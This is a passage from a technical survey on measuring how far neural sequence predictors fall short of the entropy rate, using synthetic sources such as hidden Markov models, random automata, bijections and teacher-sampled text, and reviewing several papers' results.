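Averaging the filter's log loss over a long simulated sequence also estimates the entropy rate, with a standard error of roughly 0.0006 nats after a million symbols. *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield* (2024) disputes repeated claims that no good algorithm exists for the entropy of hidden Markov models, noting that the forward algorithm already provides one.

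Three symbols are almost enough because the effect of the filter's starting value fades quickly. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) proves that under such conditions, the error from using a limited window shrinks exponentially with the window's length. For other sources, the starting value's effect fades much more slowly.

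### Random machines with many states

*Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning* (Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield, 2023) used harder sources, generated from random machines with up to thousands of states. Each state has its own probabilities for emitting 0 or 1, and the state and the emitted symbol together determine the next state. The entropy rate is again an average over states. For large machines it is close to 0.5 nats, and the lowest possible error rate is close to 25 per cent.

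After 15 symbols of context, the best possible predictor's loss could still be about 0.2 nats above the entropy rate. A predictor that always gives both symbols a probability of one half has a loss only 0.19 nats above it, so the first 15 symbols can be almost useless for prediction on these sources.

Marzen and colleagues trained several recurrent networks on the output of 100 machines, each built from 300 candidate states. All of the networks made at least about 50 per cent more errors than the minimum, roughly 37 per 100 symbols instead of 25. LSTMs with 110 units did best. The networks were small and the comparison did not include transformers, so the results don't show how far a current model would be from optimal.

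Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, used random automata that generate whole strings and then stop. Because the string so far determines the automaton's state, the entropy of a string is

$$
H = \sum_s v(s)\,H(s),
$$

where $v(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ and $H(s)$ is the entropy of the next symbol there, counting "stop" as a symbol. An automaton with one state that emits $a$ or $b$ with probability 0.45 each and stops with probability 0.1 makes 10 visits on average. Each has an entropy of 1.37 bits, so a string has 13.7 bits.

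Borenstein and colleagues built 2,100 automata with up to 16 states, sampled 20,000 strings from each, and trained 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers. For an automaton and network with average properties, the estimated excess was 8.7 bits per string for recurrent networks and 13.5 for transformers. The excess was larger for automata that produce longer strings or whose states have less in common. With other properties held equal, it was smaller for automata with higher entropy, so a high loss does not imply a large excess. They could not tune the networks for each automaton and did not vary the amount of training data, so the estimated excess is not the smallest these designs could achieve.

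### When every sequence has a new source

In these experiments, each network is trained on a single source, so the benchmark is the entropy rate. If each sequence instead comes from a source with newly drawn parameters, the benchmark is the loss of the Bayes predictor whose prior is the distribution of those parameters, as with the coin of unknown bias.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses random bijections, which pair each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. Every unused output is equally likely, so the exact entropy is $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits before the first pair and 1 bit when two outputs remain. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ bijections, too many for the network to memorize.

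A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits. Another test used hidden Markov sources with five states, with each source's probability tables given to the network at the start of the sequence. The error was 0.000075 bits over the training length of 20 steps, but rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50.

These results depend heavily on the training setup. To compare network designs, Agarwal and colleagues trained another transformer of about the same size on the hidden Markov sources, and its error was more than 600 times larger.

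| Network | Entropy error on bijections (bits) | Entropy error on hidden Markov sources (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Plain feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

Mamba is a recurrent design that controls its memory according to the input. The LSTM matched the transformer on bijections but failed on the hidden Markov sources, so a predictor that succeeds on one simple synthetic source may still fail on another.

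### Why matching the entropy is not enough

The entropy error compares the entropy of the network's prediction with that of the exact one. It can be zero for a bad predictor. If the 0.7 coin is predicted to land heads with probability 0.3, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
H(q) &= -0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.7\ln 0.7 = 0.611 = H(p), \\
L(q) &= -0.7\ln 0.3 - 0.3\ln 0.7 = 0.950.
\end{aligned}
$$

The entropies match, but the predictor has an excess loss of 0.339 nats. An expected loss equal to the irreducible loss would rule out this kind of error.

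Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that matching entropies is not sufficient in general, so they also compare whole distributions. For the hidden Markov sources, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, an average distance of 0.018 implies an average divergence of at least 0.00065 nats, about six times the reported value, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong or use another definition. The networks may still be close to optimal, but the exact size of their excess loss is uncertain.

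### Choosing between kinds of rule

The kind of rule that produced real data is rarely known in advance. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests prediction under this uncertainty by drawing each sequence's rule from one of two classes, chosen with equal probability. One class contains all bijections of 16 symbols, and the other contains only the 16 rotations, which add a fixed number to the input and wrap around at 16.

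After one pair, both classes are equally likely. If a second pair fits the same rotation, the probability of a rotation rises to 15/16, because a random bijection would fit it only one time in 15. If a third pair also fits, the probability rises to 0.995. The next output then has an entropy of 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits if all bijections consistent with the three pairs were equally likely.

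In one version, the symbols were integers with fixed meanings. In the other, the researchers shuffled the labels for every sequence and gave the new order at the start. The exact posterior is equally certain in both versions, but the networks' entropy errors differed greatly.

| Parameters | Error with fixed integers (bits) | Error with shuffled labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 0.12 | 1.28 |
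| 25 million | 0.008 | 1.20 |
| 152 million | 0.005 | 1.19 |
| 316 million | – | 1.17 |

With shuffled labels, a model more than 100 times larger was hardly better. Training the 25-million-parameter model for 500,000 steps did not help either.

The shuffled labels hid no information. A separate network learned to read the order with 100 per cent accuracy, but one that had to read the order and then apply a rotation was right only 18.6 per cent of the time. The error fell to 0.009 bits when Dalal and colleagues used arbitrary labels that stayed the same in every sequence. It was also 0.009 bits when they kept the shuffled labels but replaced rotations with involutions, which are rules that swap symbols in pairs. A network can recognize an involution by checking whether the symbols swap back, without any arithmetic.

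The loss could stay flat for a long time even when the task was learnable. In one run with fixed integers, the model treated every rule as an ordinary bijection for 80,000 steps and then suddenly began to recognize rotations.

### Transformers against an informed Bayes predictor

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on six types of source, drawing new parameters for every sequence. They measured how much the transformers' log loss exceeded that of the Bayes predictor that is given the source type and the prior, instead of comparing entropies. If the test sources come from the training prior, no network can have a lower expected loss than this predictor.

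The simplest source was a coin. One network was trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding Bayes predictors differed by 2.290 bits. The earlier formula for the extra loss from having to learn the bias gives a similar difference, since that loss is about 3.3 bits when any bias is possible and 1 bit when only two are.

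In a harder source, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of symbols. The two symbols follow separate Markov chains, but the assignment of labels to pairs is hidden and changes with every sequence. The table gives the excess loss after 1,024 tokens, relative to a predictor that is given the source's parameters.

| Predictor | Excess (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
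| Bayes predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Informed Bayes predictor | 0.038 |

The two-layer models are within 0.02 bits of the Bayes predictor that ignores the pairs, but about 0.1 bits from the one that accounts for them. A Bayes predictor's loss is therefore a valid floor only if the predictor's assumptions match how the researcher generated the data.

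Feder and Urbanke then changed the test source without retraining the networks. In one test, they used pairs of symbols from two eight-symbol chains, with an assignment of labels that had been the same throughout training, and permuted the 64 labels. Both the network and the Bayes predictor continued to interpret the labels as before, although the two symbols they read from each label no longer followed separate chains. The information that a predictor loses by assuming separate chains is

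$$
H(U'\mid U) + H(V'\mid V) - H(U',V'\mid U,V),
$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the two symbols as read from the current label and $U'$ and $V'$ are those read from the next. For one group of sources, this gives a long-run excess of 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes predictor's excess was 2.299 and the transformer's was 2.309. The transformer matched the optimal predictor for its training sources to within 0.01 bits while both were more than 2 bits from the optimum for the test source.

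They also replaced both chains in the middle of a sequence. The predicted increase in loss was 0.345 bits, twice that for replacing one chain, and the measured increase was 0.350 bits. In another test, a context appeared for the first time, so the only evidence about what followed it came from other contexts. The transformers' predictions were within 0.015 bits of the Bayes predictor's. The experiments used at most 64 symbols and 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the loss does not prove that a network computes a posterior internally.

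### Text sampled from a language model

A language model can provide a source much closer to natural text. If a researcher samples a corpus from a teacher model, the teacher's probabilities are the true ones for that corpus, so its average log loss on its own samples is an unbiased estimate of the source's entropy. The excess loss of a student trained on the corpus is the student's loss minus the teacher's, both measured on fresh text from the teacher. If the teacher's loss is 2.50 nats per token and the student's is 2.58, the excess is 0.08, apart from sampling error.

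Several details can make this figure wrong. Many programs sample only from the most likely tokens, which changes the source. The researcher must either turn this off or calculate the entropy from the restricted probabilities. The student also needs as much context as the teacher used. If the student has a different tokenizer, the entropy of the teacher's tokens is slightly higher than the lowest loss the student can reach, because more than one sequence of tokens can produce the same text.

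In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues found that students' predictions often remained surprisingly different from their teachers', even when the student had enough capacity to match the teacher exactly. They identified optimization difficulties as a main reason. Kim and colleagues later trained a single network to imitate an ensemble of eight. It did well on real text, but its loss there does not show how closely its predictions matched the ensemble's.

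A student with the same architecture as its teacher can represent the source perfectly, so any gap between them comes from limited data or imperfect training. On natural text, the gap could also come from the architecture, because nobody knows whether it can represent the distribution of human writing. Teacher-generated text also lacks any pattern the teacher failed to learn, and those patterns account for the excess loss of the best models on real text.

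### Checking the estimators themselves

An analyst can also use sources with known entropy to test a procedure for estimating entropy. The analyst runs the procedure without using the known value, compares the estimate with that value, and repeats this on many sources to see how often the procedure's stated range contains the true entropy.

The three-point formula from the section on loss curves also gives the loss with unlimited context, provided that the loss approaches this limit exponentially as context grows and is measured at evenly spaced context lengths. For the noisy two-state chain, the losses with zero, one and two previous symbols are 0.5731, 0.5399 and 0.5372 nats. The formula gives a limit of 0.5370 nats, which agrees with the bounds above.

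The same formula fails when a source's memory fades slowly. Marzen and colleagues describe a source whose best possible loss with $m+1$ symbols of context is about $1/m$ nats above its entropy rate. If the entropy rate is 0.5 nats, the losses with 11, 12 and 13 symbols are 0.6000, 0.5909 and 0.5833. From these the formula gives an estimate of 0.545, which is 0.045 nats too high even though the data contain no noise. English seems to have long memory and many rare events, so an estimator for text has to be accurate on synthetic sources that have both.

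The equivalent test for a fitted floor is to train models of several sizes on a source whose entropy is known, fit the usual curve and compare its constant with that entropy. Such direct tests seem to be rare. Open Athena's tests used losses calculated from known curves, so they checked the fitting method but not whether a real network's floor equals the entropy.

The fitted floor was above a known optimum of zero in the two closest cases, Henighan and colleagues' harder mathematics problems and the sparse autoencoders. To see whether unstructured noise could explain the autoencoders' floor, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the number of units, so a thousand times more units would remove only 24 per cent of it. For activations of similar size from GPT-2 small, the error fell as about $n^{-0.26}$.

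Synthetic text used only for training does not provide a known optimum to test against. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used about 700 training runs to fit floors for different mixtures of web pages and machine-written text. The mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web pages had the lowest floor. These floors help rank the mixtures, but because they differ, they cannot all be the entropy of the same test text. The same is true of the floors for Kim and colleagues' different recipes.

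### From synthetic sources to natural text

If a model reaches the optimum on a synthetic source, its architecture can represent that solution and training can find it. This result doesn't measure the model's excess loss on English. Excess loss can differ greatly between sources. In the permuted-label test, a nearly perfect predictor of one family of sources lost more than 2 bits per token on another.

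The two sources can even share the same underlying rule. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to predict a Boolean function's output from a copy of its input with some bits randomly flipped. Suppose the output is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and each bit has a 25 per cent chance of being flipped. Even if the network sees three 1s, the chance that the original bits were all 1 is only $0.75^3 \approx 0.42$. The most accurate rule for the noisy data is therefore to always answer 0, but on clean data this rule is wrong whenever all three bits are 1.

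Peters and colleagues found that, for random functions of a few input bits, transformers reached nearly optimal accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to learn the function itself. The transformers did learn some parity functions, and majority functions of an odd number of bits. For these, the function itself is also the best rule for predicting from noisy inputs.

Failures on synthetic sources are more directly useful for judging claims about natural text. The shuffled-label models had enough data but stayed more than one bit from the exact answer, and making them over 100 times larger barely helped. A flat loss curve on natural text is therefore not enough to show that models have reached the irreducible loss, because they may have missed a pattern in the same way.
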